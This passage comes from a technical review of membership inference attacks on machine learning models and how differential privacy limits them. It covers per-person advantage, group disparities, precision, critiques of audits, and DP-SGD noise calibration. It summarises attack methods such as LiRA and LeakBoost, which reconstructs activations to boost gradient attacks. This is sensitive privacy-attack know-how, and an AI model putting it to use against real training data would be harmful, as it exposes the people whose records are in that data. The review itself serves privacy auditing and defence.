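The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is also hard to estimate. Among 25,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 25 mistakes, and a rate of 0.001% means a quarter of a mistake on average, so the result for a single model can depend on one or two unusual records. The true positive rate is still an average over members. The attacker on model A finds 1.1% of them, but a particular person cannot tell from that number whether they are among the 1.1%.

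### The advantage against one person

Reporting the optimal advantage for each record avoids the problem with averaging. This advantage is the total variation distance between that record's own P1 and P0. The average still limits how many people can have a large advantage, so if it is 0.01, at most 2% of people can have an advantage of 0.5 or more.

Azize and Basu worked out which people are easy targets when someone publishes the average of n records, each with d features. They define a leakage score

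m = (1/n) · the sum over features of (the person's value − the population mean)² / (the population variance).

The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how unusual a record is that counts a deviation for more when the feature varies little. When n and d are both large and the features are independent, the optimal advantage against the person is

Φ(√m/2) − Φ(−√m/2).

A person is therefore easy to detect if they have rare values on many features, and the risk falls as n grows. For a typical person, m is about d/n.

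Azize and Basu tested the theory on simulated data with n = 1,000 and d = 5,000 yes-or-no features. As an illustration with the same sizes, suppose that 20% of the population has each feature. The easiest possible target has every feature and the hardest has none. In the last column, the publisher adds random noise with variance equal to the average's sampling variance, which halves every score.

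| Person | Leakage score m | Optimal advantage | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Optimal advantage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the features | 1.25 | 0.42 | 2% | 0.31 |
| Typical | 5 | 0.74 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Has every feature | 20 | 0.97 | 92% | 0.89 |

Each person contributed one record to the same average, but their chances of being confidently identified range from 2% to 92%. The noise lowers the typical person's advantage by 0.17 and the most exposed person's by only 0.08. Publishing the average of a random half of the records would have the same effect as the noise, because it also halves the scores.

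The theory covers averages, not neural networks, but one step of noisy training computes a noisy average of the gradients for a batch of records. Azize and Basu therefore suggest that auditors test a training procedure on records whose gradients are far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of the other records.

An attacker's advantage against a person also depends on the other people in the data. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of differentially private training in which each contributor chooses a level of protection. If some people choose strong protection, the procedure uses their records less often and has to use everyone else's more often to keep the batches the same size. A group of contributors could choose their levels to raise the risk to a particular person without breaking that person's formal guarantee. These attacks succeeded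 against 62% of the people targeted.

An auditor who measures an advantage for each record may wrongly conclude that someone is at risk. Suppose that the model leaks nothing and the auditor tests a fixed attack on 10,000 records, with 250 training runs that include each record and 250 that leave it out. Each estimated advantage has a standard error of up to 0.045, so the largest of the 10,000 will typically be about 0.17. Sample splitting corrects this error too, if the auditor uses half of the runs to choose the records that look most exposed and the other half to measure their advantage.

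### Minority groups can be more exposed

A small average advantage can hide people who are exposed. This matters more if those people share an ethnicity or a disability than if they are a random mix of people with unusual records.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, define a group's advantage by running the membership experiment only on records from that group. They prove that this advantage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of what the attacker sees for the group's members and for its non-members. The optimal attacker reaches this limit if they know which group each record belongs to, so the difference between two groups' optimal advantages is the difference between their distances. An attacker who doesn't know the groups may fall short, because the best rule for the whole population may not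 be the best rule for a small part of it.

To test for such gaps, Kulynych and colleagues trained 200 models of each type on random halves of a US census data set to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used a simple attack with a separate cut-off on the loss for each racial group. Against a neural network with eight hidden units, the overall advantage was only 0.004, but it differed between groups by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). Two of the smaller groups, of 1,303 and 353 people, differed from the larger ones. On hospital records, a network with 32 hidden units had an overall advantage of 0.066, and nearly every pair of groups differed.

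These results show that the groups differ, but not that the differences are large, because a test with 200 models can detect a very small gap. All the models were also trained on halves of the same data set, so the test shows a difference between the 353 people in the smallest of these groups and the others in that data set. The difference may not hold for the populations they came from.

The estimate is also unreliable for small groups. Kulynych and colleagues ran three attacks on a model that did not depend on the data it was given, so its true advantage was 0 for every group. The attack that chose the best cut-off after seeing the scores still showed a gap, which was larger for smaller groups. In a second test, it estimated an advantage of about 0.04 for a group of 50 records. An auditor who used this attack would always find that minorities are more exposed. The other attacks did not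 have this bias.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, adapted LiRA to groups by fitting its normal curves separately to each group's records. Across variants of six data sets, they found differences between groups that were not visible in the overall figures. They argue that their results for small groups are reliable because the error bars over 20 runs are narrow and two other attacks agree. This evidence is not conclusive, because a bias that raises every run by the same amount leaves the error bars narrow, and Kulynych and colleagues found one of the two other attacks to be biased for small groups.

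Both studies also tested whether methods that make a model's predictions fairer reduce the gaps in privacy, and the effect depends on the method and the data. In simulated data, Kulynych and colleagues found that fairness constraints cut the gap to about a third of its size against an attacker who sees the loss. On the hospital records, a constraint that equalised predictions across groups created a privacy gap between the largest group and three smaller ones that the unconstrained model did not have. Suleymanov and colleagues also found no uniform effect, and they report that differential privacy lowered the risk but removed nearly all of the model's accuracy for some under-represented groups.

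A guarantee for every group requires a limit that does not involve averaging. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) considers the largest total variation distance over all pairs of data sets that differ in one record. This maximum limits the advantage against each person, and therefore the gap in advantage between any two groups.

The gaps also have legal consequences. European data protection law may treat a model as personal data if outsiders can extract information about individuals from it, and the organisation responsible must show that they can't. Kulynych and colleagues warn of "privacy-washing", in which a company presents a low overall figure for a model that exposes a minority. They think regulators would more readily excuse a residual risk to scattered individuals than one concentrated in a recognisable group.

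### When few of the candidates are members

In the membership experiment, half of the candidates are members. In practice, an attacker may have a long list of people of whom only a few were in the training data. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidates are members, and that the attack has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1. It flags 60 members and 990 of the 9,900 non-members as members. The advantage is 0.5, but only 60 of the 1,050 flagged candidates, or 5.7%, are members.

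The share of accusations that are right is the attack's *precision*. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

Attacks with the same advantage can have very different precision, because precision depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, while the advantage is the difference between them.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 50% members |
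|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.7% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 67% |

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, proposed a measure based on precision for cases where members are rare, and found that earlier attacks failed in these cases. They then built an attack on the observation that a training record tends to lie near a local minimum of the loss, so that small changes to the record raise the loss. Combined with a cut-off on the loss itself, the attack reached high precision where the others seemed useless.

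Precision has the drawback of depending on π, which describes the attacker's list and not the model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* prefers the two rates for this reason. But anyone who has both rates can compute the precision for any π they think realistic, which isn't possible from the advantage alone.

### The case that audits overstate the risk

In a critical review, Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable if at least 95% of its accusations are right when 10% of candidates are members. Below that level, they argue, an accused person can plausibly deny having been in the data. This standard requires the true positive rate to be at least 171 times the false positive rate. Of 61 combinations of an attack and a data set in the literature, only 16 met it, although some of the others failed because the original papers had not published the necessary figures.

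One of the failures is the attack by Shokri and colleagues on a model trained on photographs in 100 classes. It had a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of about 3%, so its advantage was 0.96. Its precision was 97% when half the candidates were members, but would be 78% if only one in ten were.

The review also examines whether researchers attacked realistic models. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 27 used a model whose training accuracy was more than 10 percentage points above its test accuracy. Of the 50 that could be compared with the best available model, 38 used a model whose test accuracy was more than 5% lower. Eight of the 13 attacks needed too much computation by the review's standard, mostly because they required training several extra models. No attack met all of the review's conditions.

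In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested LiRA on image classifiers and a model of shopping records. They trained these with standard methods against overfitting, in some cases starting from a model already trained on other images. The attacker trained 256 shadow models and could use only those to choose the cut-off. LiRA became much weaker, and when at most 10% of candidates were members, its precision often fell from nearly perfect to substantially lower.

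Part of the fall comes from the cut-off. A cut-off chosen to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on shadow models may give a different rate on the target model, and at such low rates a small difference matters. For example, Jebreel and colleagues list a true positive rate of 4.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1% for LiRA on shopping records, which gives a precision of 82% when one record in ten is a member. If the false positive rate were 0.3% and the true positive rate stayed the same, the precision would be 60%.

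These are good reasons to distrust a large advantage measured on an overfitted laboratory model, but weaker reasons to think that people are safe. The 95% standard suits an accuser who has to prove a case, but an insurer or employer may act on weaker evidence. In the example with 100 members among 10,000 candidates, an accusation raises the probability of membership from 1% to 5.7%. The review accepts that uncertain inferences can be leads for further investigation.

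The standard for compute is also too strict for small models. It classifies an attack that trains two or more extra models as compute-intensive, but the 256 shadow models for LiRA's attack on an image classifier took only about a day to train. A hospital's risk model may take even less compute to train.

### The case that audits understate the risk

A measured advantage is only a lower bound on the optimal advantage. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that using a separate cut-off for each record greatly improves on the early attacks, so a defence that looks strong against the early attacks may fail against newer ones.

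Better attacks continue to appear. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has the whole model. The attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same activations inside the network as the candidate image. The attacker then runs an existing attack, which examines the gradient of the loss, on this new image instead of the candidate. On two standard sets of photographs, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. If the curves are concave, an area of 0.53 means an advantage of at most 0.06, and an area of 0.81 means an advantage of at least 0.38. An auditor who had tried only the existing attacks could have declared some of these models nearly safe. The gains came mainly with attacks that use gradients, and the tests covered only small images.

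The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much as the method. Guépin and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the other training records can do much better than one who knows only the population. Knowledge about the target also helps by raising π. For someone picked at random from a city, the probability of having been in a clinical study may be far below 1%. For someone the attacker saw in the waiting room of the clinic that ran the study, it may be 50%. At that probability, the attack that was right 5.7% of the time is right 86% of the time.

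The attacker does not need an exact copy of the record either. For published averages, Azize and Basu show that using a similar record multiplies √m by the cosine of the angle between the two records, after subtracting the population mean from each and scaling by the variances. With a cosine of 0.8, the advantage against the typical person in the earlier example falls only from 0.74 to 0.63.

The two cases are compatible because they concern different attackers. Laboratory results overstate what an outsider with a long list of strangers could learn from a well-trained model, but they can understate what someone with the model's parameters, or with inside knowledge about a few people, could learn from the same model.

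### Different attacks flag different people

Attacks with similar overall results may identify different people as members of the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, ran three attacks, including LiRA, on one image classifier at the same false positive rate of 10%. The attacks found sets of members with little overlap. Three copies of a single attack, built from the same data with different random seeds, also found largely different members.

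Jebreel and Sánchez cite a similar result at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When researchers repeated each of six attacks, the records flagged in both runs made up less than 40% of those flagged in either. If the two runs flag equally many records, fewer than 57% of those flagged in one run are flagged in the other. Only the simple attack on the loss, which makes no random choices, was consistent.

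If the attacks disagree because they pick up different signals, each finds people whom the others miss, and an audit with one attack understates the risk. If they disagree because the evidence about most records is weak, chance decides which records cross the cut-off, and being flagged means little for any one person.

Wang and colleagues combined several attacks, each run with several seeds, and found five times as many members of one image data set at a false positive rate of 0.1% as the best single attack. Pooling the attacks' accusations would also have pooled the false ones, so an improvement at a fixed false positive rate is a real gain in information. But part of the gain can come from averaging out the randomness of individual runs. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable across runs than the list of records above a strict cut-off,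 although the very top of the ranking still changed from run to run.

A flagged record from a single run is therefore a poor guide to who needs protection.

### What to report beside the advantage

An evaluator who publishes an advantage should add enough detail for readers to judge the risk to a particular person from a particular attacker:

- **The attacker.** What could the attacker see, what did they know about the other records, how many shadow models did they train, and which data did they use to choose the cut-off?
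- **Both error rates.** The ROC curve on a logarithmic scale is best, since readers can get the advantage, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and the precision from it. The number of non-members in the test shows how far down the curve is reliable.
- **The spread across people.** One useful figure is the share of records with an advantage above 0.1 and above 0.5, measured on different runs from those used to select them.
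- **Groups.** Each group's advantage needs its size and a confidence interval, along with what the same method reports for a model that ignores its training data.
- **Precision.** The evaluator should give it for several values of π and describe an attacker for whom each would be realistic.
- **Agreement.** At least two different kinds of attack, with several seeds each, show how much the result depends on the method.

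When retraining a model takes too much compute, the evaluator usually can't estimate how much the advantage varies from person to person. The evaluator should then report that individual risk is unknown, because a small average does not rule out full exposure for some people. With an average advantage of 0.01, for example, up to 1% of people could be fully exposed.

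## What does differential privacy guarantee about the advantage?

Measuring the risk to each person requires retraining a model thousands of times, but a developer can limit that risk in advance with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training. The amount of noise sets an upper limit on every attacker's advantage against every record, whereas attacks and retraining usually give only lower limits.

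### The definition

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

The output is everything the developer releases, such as the model's parameters. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no event can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one data set as with its neighbour. A δ above 0 allows exceptions of small total probability, and developers usually set it below 1/n, where n is the number of records. If ε and δ are both 0, the output cannot depend on the data.

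The inequality must hold for all neighbouring datasets, however unusual their records, so it protects outliers as well as typical people. S and S′ differ in only one record, so it also protects against an attacker who knows all the others.

### Three bounds from epsilon and delta

Let R be the set of outputs to which the attacker answers "member". The definition then limits the true positive rate (TPR) in terms of the false positive rate (FPR):

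TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With δ = 0, the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR, and therefore at most e^ε − 1. Yeom and colleagues proved the second bound in essentially this way. The advantage cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative for every ε above 0.69. At ε = 1, for example, it is 1.72.

*That which we call private* (2019) uses the same inequality to limit the false positive rate from below, which gives

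advantage ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + δ · e^(−ε).

This bound is 0.63 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. To reach it, an attacker would have to find every member with a false positive rate of e^(−ε). Differential privacy rules this out because its definition also applies to the outputs for which the attacker answers "non-member". An attacker who finds every member never gives that answer for a member, so with δ = 0 they can never give it for a non-member either, which makes their false positive rate 1.

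Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, use both sets of outputs. With FNR for the false negative rate, they prove that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every test between neighbours satisfies

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The advantage is 1 − (FPR + FNR), so

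advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries and colleagues derived this bound for membership inference. Ünsal (2024) compares the known bounds in *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage* and finds this one the tightest. The table gives all three bounds for δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
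| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

This is the best bound that depends only on ε, because some procedures reach it. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a disease, after adding a random whole number that equals k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). An attacker who knows which of the other patients have the disease can narrow the true count to two values, say 100 and 101. Each published number above 100 is e^ε times as probable if the target has the disease, and each number up to 100 is e^ε times as probable if not. If ε = 1, an attacker who answers "member" when the published number is above 100 has a true positive rate of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.27, so the advantage is 0.46. Other kinds of noise can leak less at the same ε. With Laplace noise,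 which is the continuous version, the largest advantage is 1 − e^(−ε/2), or 0.39 when ε = 1.

### Which attacker, and which neighbours?

Yeom and colleagues use the replace convention and consider an attacker who knows only the population. Humphries and colleagues also use the replace convention, and prove the tight bound both for that attacker and for one who knows the other n − 1 records and the two candidates for the remaining one. The inequalities of Kairouz and colleagues hold under either convention, provided that ε was calculated under that convention. If ε = 1 under the add convention, the guarantee weakens to ε = 2 under the replace convention, and the bound rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

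The bounds also require members and non-members to be independent draws from one population. Humphries and colleagues consider the extreme case of a training set whose records are all identical. A data set without the target's value then differs in all n records, so the definition limits the ratio of probabilities only to e^(nε), which is e^100 for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. When Humphries and colleagues split real data into clusters and trained on one of them, attacks could identify members perfectly even with differentially private training. The training still satisfied its guarantee because no single record had much influence.

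### Trade-off functions

The pair (ε, δ) coarsely describes what an attacker can do. The *trade-off function* f describes it fully by giving the lowest false negative rate f(α) at each false positive rate α. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses this curve as the guarantee. A procedure satisfies f-differential privacy if no test between neighbours has a false negative rate below f(α) at any false positive rate α. Random guessing has a false negative rate of 1 − α, so privacy is strong when f(α) is close to 1 − α.

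An (ε, δ) guarantee corresponds to the curve

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}.

The last two terms are the inequalities of Kairouz and colleagues, solved for the false negative rate.

At a false positive rate of α, the best attacker's advantage is 1 − α − f(α). The optimal advantage is therefore

the largest value of 1 − α − f(α) over all α,

which is the largest vertical gap between the guessing line and the curve. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the curve has a corner at α = 0.27, where f(α) is also 0.27 and the gap is 0.46. The advantage describes only this one point on the curve.

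### Normal noise

The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise to a result. Suppose one record can change the result by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ. Let μ = Δ/σ. Measured in standard deviations, a non-member's output follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and a member's follows one with mean μ in the worst case. The likelihood ratio at output o is

exp(μo − μ²/2),

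which is above 1 when o is greater than μ/2. The optimal adversary answers "member" above that point, with a true positive rate of Φ(μ/2) and a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(μ/2). The advantage is

2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

This is 0.04 at μ = 0.1, 0.38 at μ = 1 and 0.87 at μ = 3. For small μ it is about 0.4μ. The same formula holds if the result is a list of numbers, where Δ is the length of the largest possible shift. The full trade-off function is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

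The Gaussian mechanism's likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so the mechanism is not (ε, 0)-differentially private for any ε. Each δ above 0 gives a different ε. With μ = 0.925, for example, the mechanism is (4, 0.00001)-differentially private. Converting this pair into a bound on the advantage gives 0.96, although the optimal advantage is only 0.36. The bound is loose because, with such a small δ, ε depends on outputs that hardly ever occur, while the advantage depends mainly on common ones. The same mechanism is also (0, 0.36)-differentially private, and converting that pair gives exactly 0.36.

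### Training with noisy gradients

Developers train most differentially private neural networks with DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. In each step, the developer computes the gradient of the loss for each record in a random batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. The developer then sums the gradients, adds normal noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the *noise multiplier*, and updates the parameters.

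Mahloujifar and colleagues bound the advantage against this procedure without first calculating ε. In one setting with ε = 4, their bound is about 0.36, while converting ε into a bound gives about 0.97.

If every step uses all the records, they prove that T steps leak at most as much as one Gaussian release with

μ = √T / σ.

With σ = 20 and 100 steps, μ is 0.5 and the advantage is at most 0.20.

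The proof is difficult because each step may depend on the earlier ones. By the last step, the earlier outputs may already favour one answer, so the attacker no longer starts from even odds. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore use a version of the total variation distance in which one distribution is weighted by a, the likelihood ratio so far. For normal distributions with equal spread, this weighted distance grows with the gap between the means, whatever a is. They can therefore replace the last step with a comparison between normal distributions with means 0 and C, the largest possible gap, without lowering the total distance. This comparison doesn't depend on the earlier steps, so they move it to the front and repeat the argument for the new last step.

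If each record joins each batch with probability q, the attacker must detect a shift that occurs only in some steps, without knowing which. The limit on the advantage is then the total variation distance between pure noise in all T steps and noise with a shift in a random selection of steps. This distance has no simple formula, but a computer can estimate it by drawing samples from one distribution and averaging max(1 − ratio, 0), where the ratio is the other distribution's density divided by the first one's. Each term is between 0 and 1, so a million draws give a standard error of at most 0.0005. Both densities are known, so the estimate doesn't require training a model.

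These limits use the add convention. Doubling them gives limits for the replace convention, such as 0.77 for a Gaussian release with μ = 1. A direct calculation for that release gives a tighter limit of 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.68, because replacing a record shifts the sum by at most twice as much as adding one.

### A formula for the noise

Training programs often use every record once per *epoch*, or pass over the data, instead of choosing each batch independently. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, analyse training in which each record goes to one of M steps, chosen at random and afresh in each of E epochs. They prove that

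advantage ≤ ½ · √[(1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1].

The total variation distance is half the average of |likelihood ratio − 1| over non-member outputs, so it is at most half the ratio's standard deviation. If the attacker knew which step used the target, the ratio's variance would be e^(1/σ²) − 1. Since the attacker does not know, the ratio is an average over M independent possibilities, and its variance is M times smaller. The epochs are independent, so 1 plus the variance over all epochs is the product of (1 + variance) for each epoch.

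A developer can solve the formula for the noise needed to keep the advantage below a target λ of at most 0.5:

σ = 1 / √ln(1 + M · [(1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1]).

For M = 100, E = 10 and λ = 0.10, this gives σ = 1.737.

The result has several conditions:

- The developer releases only the final model.
- The comparison is between training with the target and training with a dummy record whose gradient is zero.
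- The developer fixes the number of steps, the learning rates and the other settings without looking at the data.
- The network has no layers that mix the records in a batch, such as batch normalisation.

Ertan and van Dijk also compute the worst-case distance exactly by numerical integration. In the example it is 0.079, so the formula requires more noise than necessary. Across their settings for a target of 0.10, the formula used 15% to 25% more noise than the exact method. With the exact noise level, four models were 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate on average.

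The exact noise levels correspond to values of ε between 0.94 and 1.02 at δ = 0.00001. A developer who knew only that ε was about 1 could guarantee that the advantage is at most 0.46, while the direct calculation gives an upper bound of 0.10 for the same training run.

Ertan and van Dijk tested the limit with attacks. Their best attack on an image classifier had an advantage of 0.026, compared with an exact worst case of 0.079. Against a linear model designed to be easy to attack, the measured advantage was 0.066 and the best possible was 0.078. Some models therefore leak almost as much as the limit allows. It remains unclear whether the image classifier leaks less or the attack was too weak to detect all of its leakage.

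### Other attacks

A limit on the membership advantage also limits other attacks. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who knows every record but one and has prior beliefs about the missing one. The attacker may try to single out the person, guess a sensitive attribute or reconstruct the record. Let b be the best chance of success without the release. If the procedure satisfies f-differential privacy, the chance of success with the release is at most

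1 − f(b).

The bound 1 − f(b) is also the highest true positive rate of any membership test with a false positive rate of b. The release therefore raises the chance of success by at most 1 − f(b) − b, which never exceeds the limit on the membership advantage.

For a Gaussian release with μ = 1, a guess that someone has a condition affecting one person in 10,000 can be right at most 0.33% of the time, up from 0.01% without the release. A guess that would be right half the time without the release can be right at most 84% of the time with it. Whatever the initial chance of being right, the release raises it by at most 38 percentage points.

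Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues found that their bounds let developers add about 20% less noise than earlier methods at the same level of risk. In one language-model experiment, accuracy rose from 52% to 70% with the same limit of 0.15 on the rise in an attacker's success. They warn that a developer could make a release look safe by assuming an unrealistically low b.

The guarantee applies to whatever counts as one record. For a language model this is often a document, and one person's information may appear in many documents. If μ = 1 for one document, μ can be as high as 5 for a person with five documents, which raises the limit on the advantage from 0.38 to 0.99.

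### Is a small total variation distance enough?

Since the total variation distance limits so many attacks, a developer could drop ε and promise only that the distance between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most η. This is a weak promise, equivalent to (0, η)-differential privacy.

Suppose a hospital with n patients publishes one patient's complete record, chosen at random. Changing one patient's record affects the output only if the hospital picks that patient, so the total variation distance is 1/n. With 10,000 patients, the optimal advantage against each of them is only 0.0001, even though the hospital always publishes someone's complete record.

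The advantage is 0.0001 for every person, so measuring it separately for each person doesn't reveal the problem. It describes each person's risk before the hospital chooses someone, and the person the hospital chooses is then fully exposed.

A stricter limit does not solve this. Replacing one record at a time turns any data set into any other of the same size in at most n steps, so their output distributions are at most nη apart. If η is 0.01/n, the distance is at most 0.01 for any two data sets, and the release is almost useless. A useful release needs η to be much closer to 1/n or above it, and a limit of 1/n already permits the hospital's procedure.

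An (ε, δ) guarantee with δ below 1/n rules out publishing one of the n records at random. A given record is published with probability 1/n if it is in the data and 0 if it is not, so the definition requires δ to be at least 1/n, whatever ε is. With δ = 0, Bayes' rule implies that no output can raise the odds of membership by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, a 1% probability of membership can rise to at most 2.7%, whereas a limit on the total variation distance alone allows it to rise to 100%.

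The table compares three guarantees that all cap the advantage at 0.38. It gives the highest true positive rate each allows.

| Guarantee | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.81, δ = 0 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 22% |
| Gaussian, μ = 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| Total variation distance only | 38% | 39% | 48% |

### Combining several releases

A hospital may publish a statistic every month, and an attacker can combine them. The advantage of each release does not determine the combined advantage. Consider two procedures that each have an advantage of 0.01 per release, with independent randomness each time:

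- One gives a noisy hint about membership that is right 50.5% of the time. After 100 releases, an attacker who goes with the majority has an advantage of about 0.08.
- The other reveals membership outright with probability 0.01 and otherwise reveals nothing. After 100 releases, the attacker has learned the answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.63.

Ghazi and Issa show that if we know only a limit η on each distance, the limit after k releases is 1 − (1 − η)^k, which the second procedure reaches. Knowing ε can lower this limit considerably. The noisy hint has ε = 0.02, and the exact composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues gives a limit of 0.08 after 100 releases. Simply adding up the ε values instead gives a total ε of 2 and a limit of 0.76.

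Combining an (ε, δ) guarantee with a limit η on the advantage gives the best results, and Ghazi and Issa derive the exact limit for procedures that satisfy both. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the advantage of one release could be as high as 0.46. Suppose the developer also knows that it is at most η = 0.32. After five releases, the limit on the advantage is 0.75 from ε alone, 0.86 from η alone and 0.63 from the two together. In the worst case for the combined guarantee, each release reveals nothing with probability 0.3 and otherwise reveals as much as ε allows.

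Ghazi and Issa therefore recommend reporting the total variation distance in addition to ε and δ. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) extends the exact calculation to procedures that satisfy more than one (ε, δ) pair. A limit η on the distance is the special case in which one pair is (0, η).
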